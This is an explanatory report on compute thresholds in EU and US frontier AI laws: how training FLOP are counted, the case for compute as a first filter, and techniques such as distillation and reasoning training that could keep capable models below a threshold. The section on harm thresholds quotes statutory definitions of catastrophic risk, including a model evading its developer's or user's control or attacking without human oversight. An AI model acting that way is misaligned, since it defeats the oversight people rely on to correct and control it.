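# Fixed compute and capability thresholds in frontier AI law: how they are set, revised and avoided

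## What thresholds in AI law measure and what they trigger

Lawmakers who want special rules for the most advanced AI models have to define which models the rules cover. The European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois all do this by the number of calculations used to train a model. Each law sets a fixed number, called a threshold. Developers may lawfully exceed it, but they then take on extra duties, which may include publishing how they manage severe risks or reporting accidents to a public authority.

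The threshold in the statute stays fixed while chips get cheaper, training methods improve and developers learn exactly where it is. Most disputes about these laws arise from this. People disagree over whether a threshold can move in only one direction, whether developers design their models to stay under it, and whether other models replace those the law restricts. The answers depend partly on what the law counts.

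### Counting the arithmetic

A language model is a program built around a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the developer runs text through the model as tokens (short words or parts of longer ones), compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. This process consists of additions and multiplications. One addition or multiplication of two numbers in the decimal format that computer chips use is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. The laws count this total, however long training takes, whereas chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second.

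The totals are so large that engineers write them as powers of ten. The European threshold is 10^25, a one followed by 25 zeros, and the American thresholds are 10^26, ten times as high.

Nobody counts the operations one by one. For the usual kind of language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well over the European threshold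 and only about a third of the American one.

Developers can also calculate the figure from the hardware. If a developer runs 20,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip averages 40% of its peak of 10^15 operations per second, the total is about 6.9 × 10^25 operations. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods, which it calls architecture-based and hardware-based, in an annex to its guidelines on the EU's AI Act.

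Both estimates can be far off. In the hardware example, the result depends heavily on the 40% figure: at 30% the same chips yield 5.2 × 10^25, and at 60% they pass 10^26. The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones. For a very large model that reads passages of about 8,000 tokens, the omitted computation equals a few per cent of the estimate, but with passages of 128,000 tokens it can equal more than half. Some models also use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, and putting their full parameter count into the formula will overstate the total many times over.

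The largest gap may come from training after the first run. Developers fine-tune the model on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the successful ones. Those attempts use operations that the count of original training text leaves out, but the California act includes the first run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The New York and Illinois texts use the same words. A developer whose first run took 8 × 10^25 operations, and who then uses 30% more on reinforcement learning, reaches 1.04 × 10^26 and crosses the threshold without starting a new model.

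An error of a third in a compute estimate can decide the legal status of a model at 9 × 10^25, which is close to a threshold, but changes nothing for a model at 10^24 or 10^27. The developer makes this estimate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter of November 2026 in which civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding EU duties rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, including those about compute use.

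### The laws as of December 2026

The table follows the statutory texts. For the EU, it uses the consolidated wording in the European Commission's *Article 51*. For California, it uses the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, titled *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). For New York, it uses the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois row follows the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official text from before final passage. The starting dates in that row match those in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note on the bill that went to the governor.

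| Law | Compute line | Revenue condition | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP; creates a presumption that the provider can contest | None | Notify the Commission; evaluate and attack-test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; guard against theft and misuse | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission can fine since 2 August 2026 |
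| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Fuller duties if gross revenue, with affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year | All covered developers: transparency report at release, incident reports within 15 days. Large ones also: a published risk framework and summaries of risk assessments | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | Close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a covered model | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
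| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Close to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027; risk framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

In December 2026, developers are subject to two of these laws and are preparing for two more. The EU dates come from The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed much of the AI Act but left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Governor Newsom signed the California act on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025), and the Illinois act was signed on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

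Compute thresholds have different legal effects in the EU and the US. In the EU, they serve as evidence. Article 51 asks whether a model has "high impact capabilities", and training compute above 10^25 creates a presumption that it does. A provider whose model meets the threshold, or is expected to, has two weeks to notify the Commission and must explain how it estimated the compute, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The provider may then argue that the model's capabilities show it poses no systemic risk despite the compute used, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes. The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25. If neither the provider nor the Commission acts, compute alone determines how the model is classified.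 The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists the duties that follow.

The three states' acts define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers cannot exempt a model above this threshold by arguing that it is harmless, and the acts give officials no power to add a dangerous model that falls below it. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that this may require further legislation.

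The state acts count integer operations, which are calculations with whole numbers, as well as floating-point operations, while Article 51 mentions only floating-point ones. Chips can do some training calculations in either format, so counting both prevents developers from lowering their total simply by switching formats.

Besides its 10^25 threshold, the EU has a lower one, at 10^23, which marks where a model starts to count as general-purpose. Providers of models above it have lighter duties, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The lower figure comes from guidelines, not the act, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as the compute typical of a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. By the formula above, a model of that size reaches 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens. Commission experts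 found that eight existing models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters used from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 in training, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, so the threshold falls in the lower part of that range.

The EU guidelines treat a modification to another company's model as significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and the modifier can then acquire duties of its own. If the modifier of a systemic-risk model cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. The California act has no such fraction. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 test, and on a natural reading a company that only fine-tunes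 another company's very large model does not qualify. Because the definition includes "intends to use", a developer can come under the act when it starts a training run, long before the model is finished.

The state acts apply to any developer whose models people can use in California, New York or Illinois, which in practice means every major developer in the world, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* observes. Davis Wright Tremaine call the three acts a de facto national standard.

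In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A 2026 federal order leaves it to the director of the National Security Agency, the country's electronic intelligence service, to define which models are covered. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties for systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold the government sets by decree.

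### Four things a line can measure

A legislature can set a threshold by compute, by what a model can do, by the developer's size, or by the harm the model could be expected to cause. The laws in the table use all four measures, but for different purposes.

Compute is an input to training. The developer knows the amount roughly before training starts and fairly well afterwards, without having to run the model. It does not measure what the model can do.

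A capability threshold depends on what tests show. The EU has the clearest example, since its legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", and training compute only creates a presumption that it does. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* reproduces the passage of the act that explains the phrase as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard moves as the best models improve, so a model that met it in 2024 may fall well short two years later, even though its training compute has not changed. When the Commission designates a model, it works from a list of criteria in an annex to the act, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduce. The criteria include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. They also include the model's reach, which is not a capability. The act presumes a high impact on the European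 market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

The state acts also include capability thresholds, but they leave companies to set them. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on those assessments. It must then follow the approach it has described.

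A developer trigger depends on the company. One example is the $500 million revenue test, which matters only for a company that has already crossed the compute threshold. In California, a start-up with $50 million in revenue that trains a model at 2 × 10^26 operations must issue a short transparency report at release, covering such things as intended uses, languages and restrictions. It must also report incidents promptly and be honest in its public statements about catastrophic risk. A company with $2 billion in revenue and an identical model must do all of that and also provide the risk framework, the results of its risk assessments, and regular summaries to the state of the risks from its own internal use of the model. If the larger company instead trains a model at 9 × 10^25 and has never started a larger one, it has no obligations under the act. An analysis by the California State Assembly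 shows that amendments to the bill introduced the lighter tier for companies under $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York's legislature also first defined large developers by compute, then replaced that test with California's revenue figure in the 2026 amendments.

Harm is the hardest of the four to set a threshold for, because the threshold has to cover events that have not happened. California, New York and Illinois share a definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful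 human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Risks from information that is already public in much the same form do not count. Losses from separate incidents are not added together, so ten attacks that cause $200 million in damage each would fall below the threshold, even though they total $2 billion.

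The harm figures in these acts define which risks a developer already over the compute threshold must address in its framework. They do not determine which developers have duties. Separately, harm that has actually occurred can trigger an incident report. The theft of a frontier model's parameters, for instance, is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if death or bodily injury results. According to the California Assembly's analysis, some of these categories were narrowed in this way.

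### Thresholds and ceilings

A ceiling is a line that a developer may not cross, or may cross only with permission. No compute figure in the table is a ceiling, although people in public debate speak of 10^25 or 10^26 as a "limit". A developer may train at 10^27 in California, provided it publishes and reports what the act requires.

The first version of New York's law came closer to a ceiling. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) summarises the December 2025 text as prohibiting deployments that pose critical harm risks. The threshold was expected harm, and a developer whose model crossed it could not deploy the model. Governor Hochul signed the bill but objected in a memorandum that it lacked "adequate specificity". She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance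 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new text repeals the old article and contains no such prohibition.

New York's law requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of their share of the administrative costs. The statement covers matters such as names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and nothing in the provision lets the state refuse a complete filing because the model is dangerous. The line is therefore a threshold. It would be a ceiling if the legislature had given the office the power to refuse.

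### Ratchet, drift, substitution and replacement

Four terms describe what can happen to a line, or around it, after a legislature has drawn it.

A ratchet is a rule that people can change, or in practice do change, in only one direction. A statute that allowed an agency to raise a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27, but never to lower it, would be a ratchet by design. A rule can also become a ratchet through politics, if every later change goes the same way. Article 51 has the Commission amend the figures to reflect the state of the art and doesn't specify a direction, so it is not a ratchet on its face.

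The coverage of a fixed threshold can drift without any amendment to the law. Crowell & Moring write that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are right, a law meant for the few most advanced models will by then cover a large part of the industry.

In substitution, the same developer changes how it builds or runs its model to stay below the threshold. It might plan a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, stop at 9 × 10^25, and make up the difference by letting the finished model work longer on each question. That extra work is inference compute, which these training thresholds do not count. A developer may also do this because it is cheaper, so a model just under a threshold does not prove avoidance.

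Replacement involves a second company. For example, a company might withhold a model from European customers to avoid the duties that apply above 10^25 FLOP, and those customers might switch to a rival's model, perhaps a smaller one or one from another country. They could then still buy much of what the withheld model could do. An inspector with full access to the first company's records would not detect this, because the evidence is in what its former customers use instead.

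## The case for a compute number as a first filter

In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. He asked whether the law should depend on the computation and money spent on a model or on the risks it actually poses. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same number of operations. Defenders of the number agree that training compute is a poor measure of danger, and claim only that it is the best available way to decide which models to examine.

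*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends this view most fully. The Institute for Law and AI's article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches much the same position from a legal perspective. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written a month after the veto, is a shorter and more combative defence.

### What compute has going for it

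More training compute generally produces a more capable model. Researchers have found that a model's loss (the error in its predictions) falls regularly as training compute rises, a pattern called a scaling law, and lower loss tends to bring better results on practical tasks. A more capable model can give more help to someone who wants to misuse it, and more people will rely on it, so its failures matter more. Heim and Koessler therefore expect risk to rise with compute, though only loosely.

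Compute is also a single quantity that is easy to count, and unlike a benchmark, a count of operations does not go out of date as models improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* acknowledges that the industry still has no standard method for measuring and reporting the total. Heim and Koessler reply that the exact method hardly matters because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. Their argument holds except for runs close to the threshold.

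Developers have to forecast a model's total training compute when they budget for tens of thousands of chips, so a law can use a compute threshold to require them to protect the model against theft while it is still in training. Test results are available only during or after training, and the number of users is known only after release.

Outsiders could check a developer's compute figure. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so an official could use their records to estimate the compute used in a training run without seeing the developer's data or model design.

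Finally, a compute threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a final training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. They assumed a low rental price for chips and left out staff and earlier experiments. At those prices a university laboratory will not cross either threshold by accident, though this protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, which keeps the burden on the industry low.

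Heim and Koessler also argue that developers cannot easily avoid the threshold, because a model trained with the same methods but less compute is weaker. Critics such as the computer scientist Sara Hooker argue that other techniques can make up the difference.

### What the regulator takes on trust

Two of these properties, compute's correlation with capability and the high cost of large runs, hold even if developers lie to the authorities about their compute totals.

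Both the compute count and the forecast come from the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes rely on self-reported figures and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. Outside verification would require cloud companies to report their customers' usage, or chips that can prove how much computation they have done. Cloud records would not cover developers that train models in their own data centres.

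Transformer argues that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of being caught. This is a persuasive reason to doubt that companies will train frontier models in secret, but it is weaker when a company can choose among several defensible compute estimates, one of which falls below the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warns that a rule may fail if each company alone decides whether the rule applies to it, and cites an earlier AI policy in New York.

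### From selection to examination

The argument for a compute filter starts with dangers that no model yet poses, which Transformer calls "anticipated" risks. Its main example is a model that gives an amateur real help in building a biological weapon. Nobody can predict which model will do this first, because abilities sometimes appear abruptly as models grow. For example, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to pass-or-fail scoring. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* replies that passing or failing is often what matters, such as when a model gives someone instructions that either work or don't.

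If dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, models have to be tested for them before release. But thorough testing is slow and expensive, and most models are too weak to justify it. The most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so defenders of compute thresholds would set one just above the models already known to be safe and test the models that exceed it. Only those that show a dangerous capability would need safeguards. If a whole generation of models turns out to be harmless, the regulator can raise the threshold and wait for the next generation.

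Heim and Koessler therefore argue that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final duties. Crossing a compute threshold can justify a notification, a round of tests and some precautions, such as tighter security, provided the developer may drop the precautions if they prove unnecessary. It should not determine which safeguards the model needs permanently. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and investigate further only if it does.

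The EU's presumption comes close to this design because it can be contested. The American state acts are further from it because the reporting duties still apply to a model after a reassuring result. Under Heim and Koessler's rule, that is tolerable as long as the duties stay light.

Even a compute filter that selects the right models achieves little if the capability tests in the second stage are unreliable. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that a model's measured capability depends on how much inference compute the testers allow and how they allocate it, so a single score cannot describe a frontier model.

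### The price of a wrong catch

Any threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Suppose developers release 1,000 general-purpose models in a year, 20 of which could give serious help with an attack. All figures in this example are invented. The legislature is choosing between a high compute threshold that selects 40 models and a low one that selects 150. Testing a model and reporting the results costs $500,000. Banning a harmless model costs its developer and users $200 million in lost value.

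| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 15 | 19 |
| Dangerous models missed | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless models caught | 25 | 131 |
| Cost of wrong catches if the duty is to test and report | $12.5 million | $65.5 million |
| Cost of wrong catches if the duty is a prohibition | $5 billion | $26.2 billion |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches four more dangerous models and 106 more harmless ones. Under a duty to test and report, covering the extra harmless models costs $53 million, or about $13 million for each additional dangerous model caught. Under a prohibition, it costs $21.2 billion, or $5.3 billion for each. A threshold that is reasonable for a reporting duty can therefore be far too expensive for a ban, which is why Heim and Koessler say that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds.

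In the same example, having no filter would mean also testing the remaining 850 models, which would cost $425 million and find the one dangerous model that the low threshold missed. Transformer likewise argues that proposals to judge every model directly by its capabilities would require someone to pay for thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no such risk, and that many start-ups could not afford them.

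The cost of missed models is harder to estimate. A dangerous model below the threshold reaches the market untested, whether the law requires a report or imposes a ban above it. But a ban would have given more protection had the model been caught, because it stops every model it catches, while testers make mistakes. If testers recognise four dangerous models in five, the high threshold with testing stops 12 of the 15 dangerous models it catches and lets three through. Banning everything above the threshold would stop those three as well, but blocking the harmless models would cost $5 billion.

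Whether that is too much depends on the expected harm. If each dangerous model released causes $100 million in harm, testing at the low threshold is well worth its cost, but a ban is not. If each causes $10 billion, even a ban at the low threshold is worth its cost. So people who agree on how well compute predicts danger can still disagree about where to set the threshold and what rules should apply above it.

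*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals for international AI agreements that set figures for training compute. The proposals differ on the level above which they would prohibit training, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Three of them also set a lower threshold above which a run needs a licence or monitoring, and each puts it at one hundredth of its prohibition level.

### Compromises between what matters and what can be measured

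The California report, which Newsom commissioned in the month of his veto, describes thresholds in general as "pragmatic compromises" between what ought to attract scrutiny and what an official can measure. Most risks vary continuously, but a threshold divides developers or models into two groups. US banking law has the same difficulty. It treats banks with at least $250 billion in assets as systemically important, although a bank does not suddenly become dangerous when it reaches that size.

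Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers start with a rule's purpose. A law to protect start-ups could base its threshold on company size, a law against misuse on test results, and a law concerned with disruption across society on the number of users. Lawmakers should then ask how early anyone can know the figure, whether experts agree on how to measure it, and whether an outsider can confirm it. These practical questions can lead a legislature to choose a measure less closely tied to its purpose, which is how training compute came to stand in for capability, misuse and harm.

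Compute does well on timing and fairly well on measurement, but sources differ on how easily outsiders can confirm it. Heim and Koessler consider compute much easier to verify than capabilities, while Bommasani and colleagues observe that an outsider may be able to repeat a risk evaluation, whereas checking compute may require monitoring the machines. Both can be right, because they are considering different inspectors. A data-centre operator can count chip-hours without learning what the model can do, while a researcher with access to the released model can test it but cannot recount the operations used to train it.

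The California report supports compute thresholds less strongly than their defenders do. It advises against using compute alone and concludes that, "if used at all", it works best as an easy initial screen. It also recommends having a way to replace compute with another measure, as well as a way to change the threshold.

### How weak is the link to risk?

The obvious objection to a compute filter is that it selects on the wrong property, which would make it useless. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because three imperfect links connect the two: compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were independent, compute and risk would correlate at only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. The last link depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to cause harm and how well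 hospitals or network defenders cope.

The link between compute and capability is the easiest to test. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied how 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 scored on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Across all the models, training compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Even among models from the same developer, and after allowing for release date, those at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as those at the 90th to reach the same score. If that spread held near the legal thresholds, an efficient model trained with 10^25 operations could match an inefficient one trained with 4 × 10^26.

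The same study also supports the defenders. When Mertens and colleagues broke down the scores of the best models, compute accounted for 80–90% of their performance. Developers' particular skills mattered much more among smaller models. A filter meant to find the first model with a new ability has to work among the best models, where the correlation was strong. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that larger models sometimes score below smaller ones before further training, but that compute more reliably predicts the level models can reach after it. A regulator deciding what to examine is interested in that level.

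Heim and Koessler also reply by ranking compute against other possible measures. They say capability tests track risk better than compute does, but are harder to carry out and easier to game. Direct estimates of risk would be ideal, they say, but are the least mature. Transformer considers user numbers and money spent worse guides to performance than compute.

Some of these replies have held up better than others. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the first large training run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew. Since then reinforcement learning and inference compute have become relatively more important, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the compute of that first run as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. The European and American laws also count later training, but not inference. In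 *Beyond Training* (2026), Ansari rejects the claim that training compute determines capability at the frontier, but keeps the thresholds as a "pre-screen" that is necessary but not sufficient.

The defence also covers only some risks. Transformer explicitly sets aside what should happen once smaller models gain dangerous abilities. Specialised models may never come near the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers set to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. The state acts have no equivalent and cover only general-purpose models, so specialised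 tools need other rules.

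## The case that developers can build around the number

Critics of compute thresholds point to the many other changes a developer can make to offset the capability lost by training a model with less compute. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the thresholds "shortsighted" and expects them to fail because she finds the link between compute and risk uncertain and fast-changing. She also cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people start aiming at it.

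Some of her evidence comes from a public ranking of freely available models. Over two years, the average score of the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15%. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look because they use parameter count rather than training compute. A small model trained on 22 times as much text as a model 22 times its size uses the same training compute.

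Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, list techniques that could keep a capable model under a threshold and propose wording to counter each. They want to keep thresholds and repair them. In *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, the research institute Epoch AI adds reasoning training to the list. Hooker led a research group at Cohere, another AI developer, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* presents her argument to policymakers. Some of the critics therefore work for companies that such laws can bind, which is a reason to look closely at their numbers.

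### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student depends on the compute used to train both models and to generate those outputs. According to Epoch AI, policies typically count only the compute used to train the student.

DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation reduces compute by up to about tenfold, but they mix two kinds of comparison. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter student of OpenAI's models, used a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, but that ratio doesn't show whether Orca performed as well. When Pistillo and Villalobos compare distilled and ordinary models of equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

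Even that smaller factor matters near a threshold. A developer that would ordinarily need 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model could match that model with 8 × 10^25 and stay below the American threshold.

A company could also train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only students. Pistillo and Villalobos call this an "incognito" model. In California, the unreleased teacher would still make the company a frontier developer, because the definition depends on training. But the students would fall outside the definition of a frontier model, so the company could probably release them without a transparency report.

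To close the gap, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that a law could cover every model distilled from one above the threshold. This would include models made by very small teams, such as the six people who built Orca. Alternatively, the law could apply a threshold ten times lower to distilled models, which would be 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. They counted fewer than 40 organisations with a model above 10^24 at the end of 2024. The EU may be able to cover distilled models without amending its law, because Article 51 does not rely on compute alone, as the law firm Fenwick observes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*.

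Distillation is limited as a way around a threshold because somebody must first train the teacher model. A regulator can still find the first model with a dangerous ability by looking at the teacher, if the teacher's developer is within the regulator's reach and reports honestly. The regulator is more likely to miss the models later distilled from it, which take less compute to train.

### Fine-tuning, enlarging and reusing a model

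Suppose a developer has trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and wants a better one. Training a new model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would cross the American threshold. If the law counted each stage of training separately, the developer could instead add 3 × 10^25 operations of general training to the old model without crossing the threshold. Executive Order 14110 left it unclear whether such later training counted.

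Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning compute only once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, in one round or several. They think counting all of it goes too far. Most fine-tuning adds very little compute, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

The 15% comes from a scaling law in which a model's loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Increasing compute by 14.4% lowers the loss by about 2%, because 1.144^−0.15 ≈ 0.98. The random variation in their data is about 1%, so they treat a 2% fall as the smallest they can confidently call an improvement. The smallest increase in compute that produces a detectable improvement is therefore 14.4%, which they round to 15%.

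This derivation assumes that an operation used for fine-tuning improves a model about as much as one used for the original training. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention an exception in a footnote, a method that drastically improved performance on practical tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

A developer can also build a small trained model into a larger one and then train the larger model. It learns faster than one trained from scratch, and the compute savings reported in published experiments range from 20% to 76%. Those experiments used models such as BERT-Base and GPT2-Medium, which are tiny by current standards, and the 76% comes from an image model, so the same savings may not hold at 10^26 operations.

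If the law adds up the compute used in all stages, a developer cannot avoid the threshold by enlarging a model in several small steps. But the total may still be lower than for an equally capable model trained from scratch. To allow for a 50% saving, Pistillo and Villalobos would apply a threshold of 5 × 10^25 to enlarged models in the United States, or 2 × 10^25 to allow for the largest reported saving.

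The savings from reuse are larger in reinforcement learning, where researchers have used old agents to teach new ones. In one experiment, the new agent needed about a tenth of the steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and then surpassed its final performance by 42%. In another, reuse cut the compute needed to match an earlier agent by a factor of 10 to 15, and the compute needed to surpass it by a factor of two to five. These agents were trained on particular tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how much a developer of a general-purpose language model would save.

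### Reasoning training

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to work through problems in many steps before answering. The European and Californian laws include this training in their compute counts, but they give every operation the same weight, although some operations add far more capability than others.

Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH test. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training used less than 10% of the compute in GPT-4o's original training, and that using the same amount for more ordinary training would have barely changed the scores. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, and o1-high also thinks for longer when it answers, so part of the gain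 comes from inference. DeepSeek's R1-Zero provides clearer evidence. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as the base model's original training.

These results are a problem for the 15% rule, which would leave o1's reasoning training out of the count. Counting it in full would make little difference, since adding 10% changes a model's status only if the model was already close to the threshold.

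Reasoning training also weakens the reply that the first model with a new ability will always be above the threshold. In autumn 2024 the policy writer Dean Ball judged that o1-preview and o1-mini probably would not have counted as covered models under SB 1047.

A law could give reasoning training more weight. Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute" a highly promising measure. It adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the methods. A model might use 6 × 10^25 operations of ordinary training and 10^25 of reasoning training, for a plain total of 7 × 10^25. If each reasoning operation counts as five ordinary ones, the total becomes 1.1 × 10^26 and the model crosses the American threshold, but if each counts as three, the total is 9 × 10^25 and the model stays below. Epoch AI warns that researchers still poorly understand how many ordinary operations a reasoning operation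 is worth, and that the answer may depend on how strong the base model is.

Some training compute also goes into models that the developer never sells. Reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, take substantial compute to build and run, and Epoch AI finds that regulatory counts miss it. Generating training text with another model can also take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took roughly a quarter of the original training compute. The EU counts this compute, but Executive Order 14110 did not.

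Epoch AI concludes that lawmakers cannot keep up just by revising the threshold. Revision would be enough if the only change were that ordinary training was becoming more efficient. Epoch AI does not reject compute thresholds, however, because it expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the largest compute budgets.

### Inference compute

Training thresholds don't count inference compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer who raises inference compute to 100 to 1,000 times the usual level can reach the same performance with about a hundredth of the training compute. Beyond that the gains usually level off, except in mathematics and coding, where a further increase in inference can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. In one coding experiment, researchers had a model make many attempts at each problem, and a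 thousandfold increase in inference compute had the same effect as increasing training compute more than a hundredfold.

A model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 to generate each token. If it used 10^14 per token instead, it might perform like a model trained with 10^26, although its training total under the law would still be 10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos would treat it as if it had been trained with 10^26.

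They also doubt that many companies would do this, because it makes every answer more expensive. A rough calculation supports them. A model actually trained with 10^26 operations would use about 10^12 per token, a hundredth of what the workaround uses. The workaround saves 9.9 × 10^25 operations in training but uses an extra 9.9 × 10^13 on every token, so the saving is gone after a trillion tokens. A company with millions of users would pass that point quickly, but a group that only wants to solve a few hundred hard problems, such as finding flaws in one piece of software, might never reach it.

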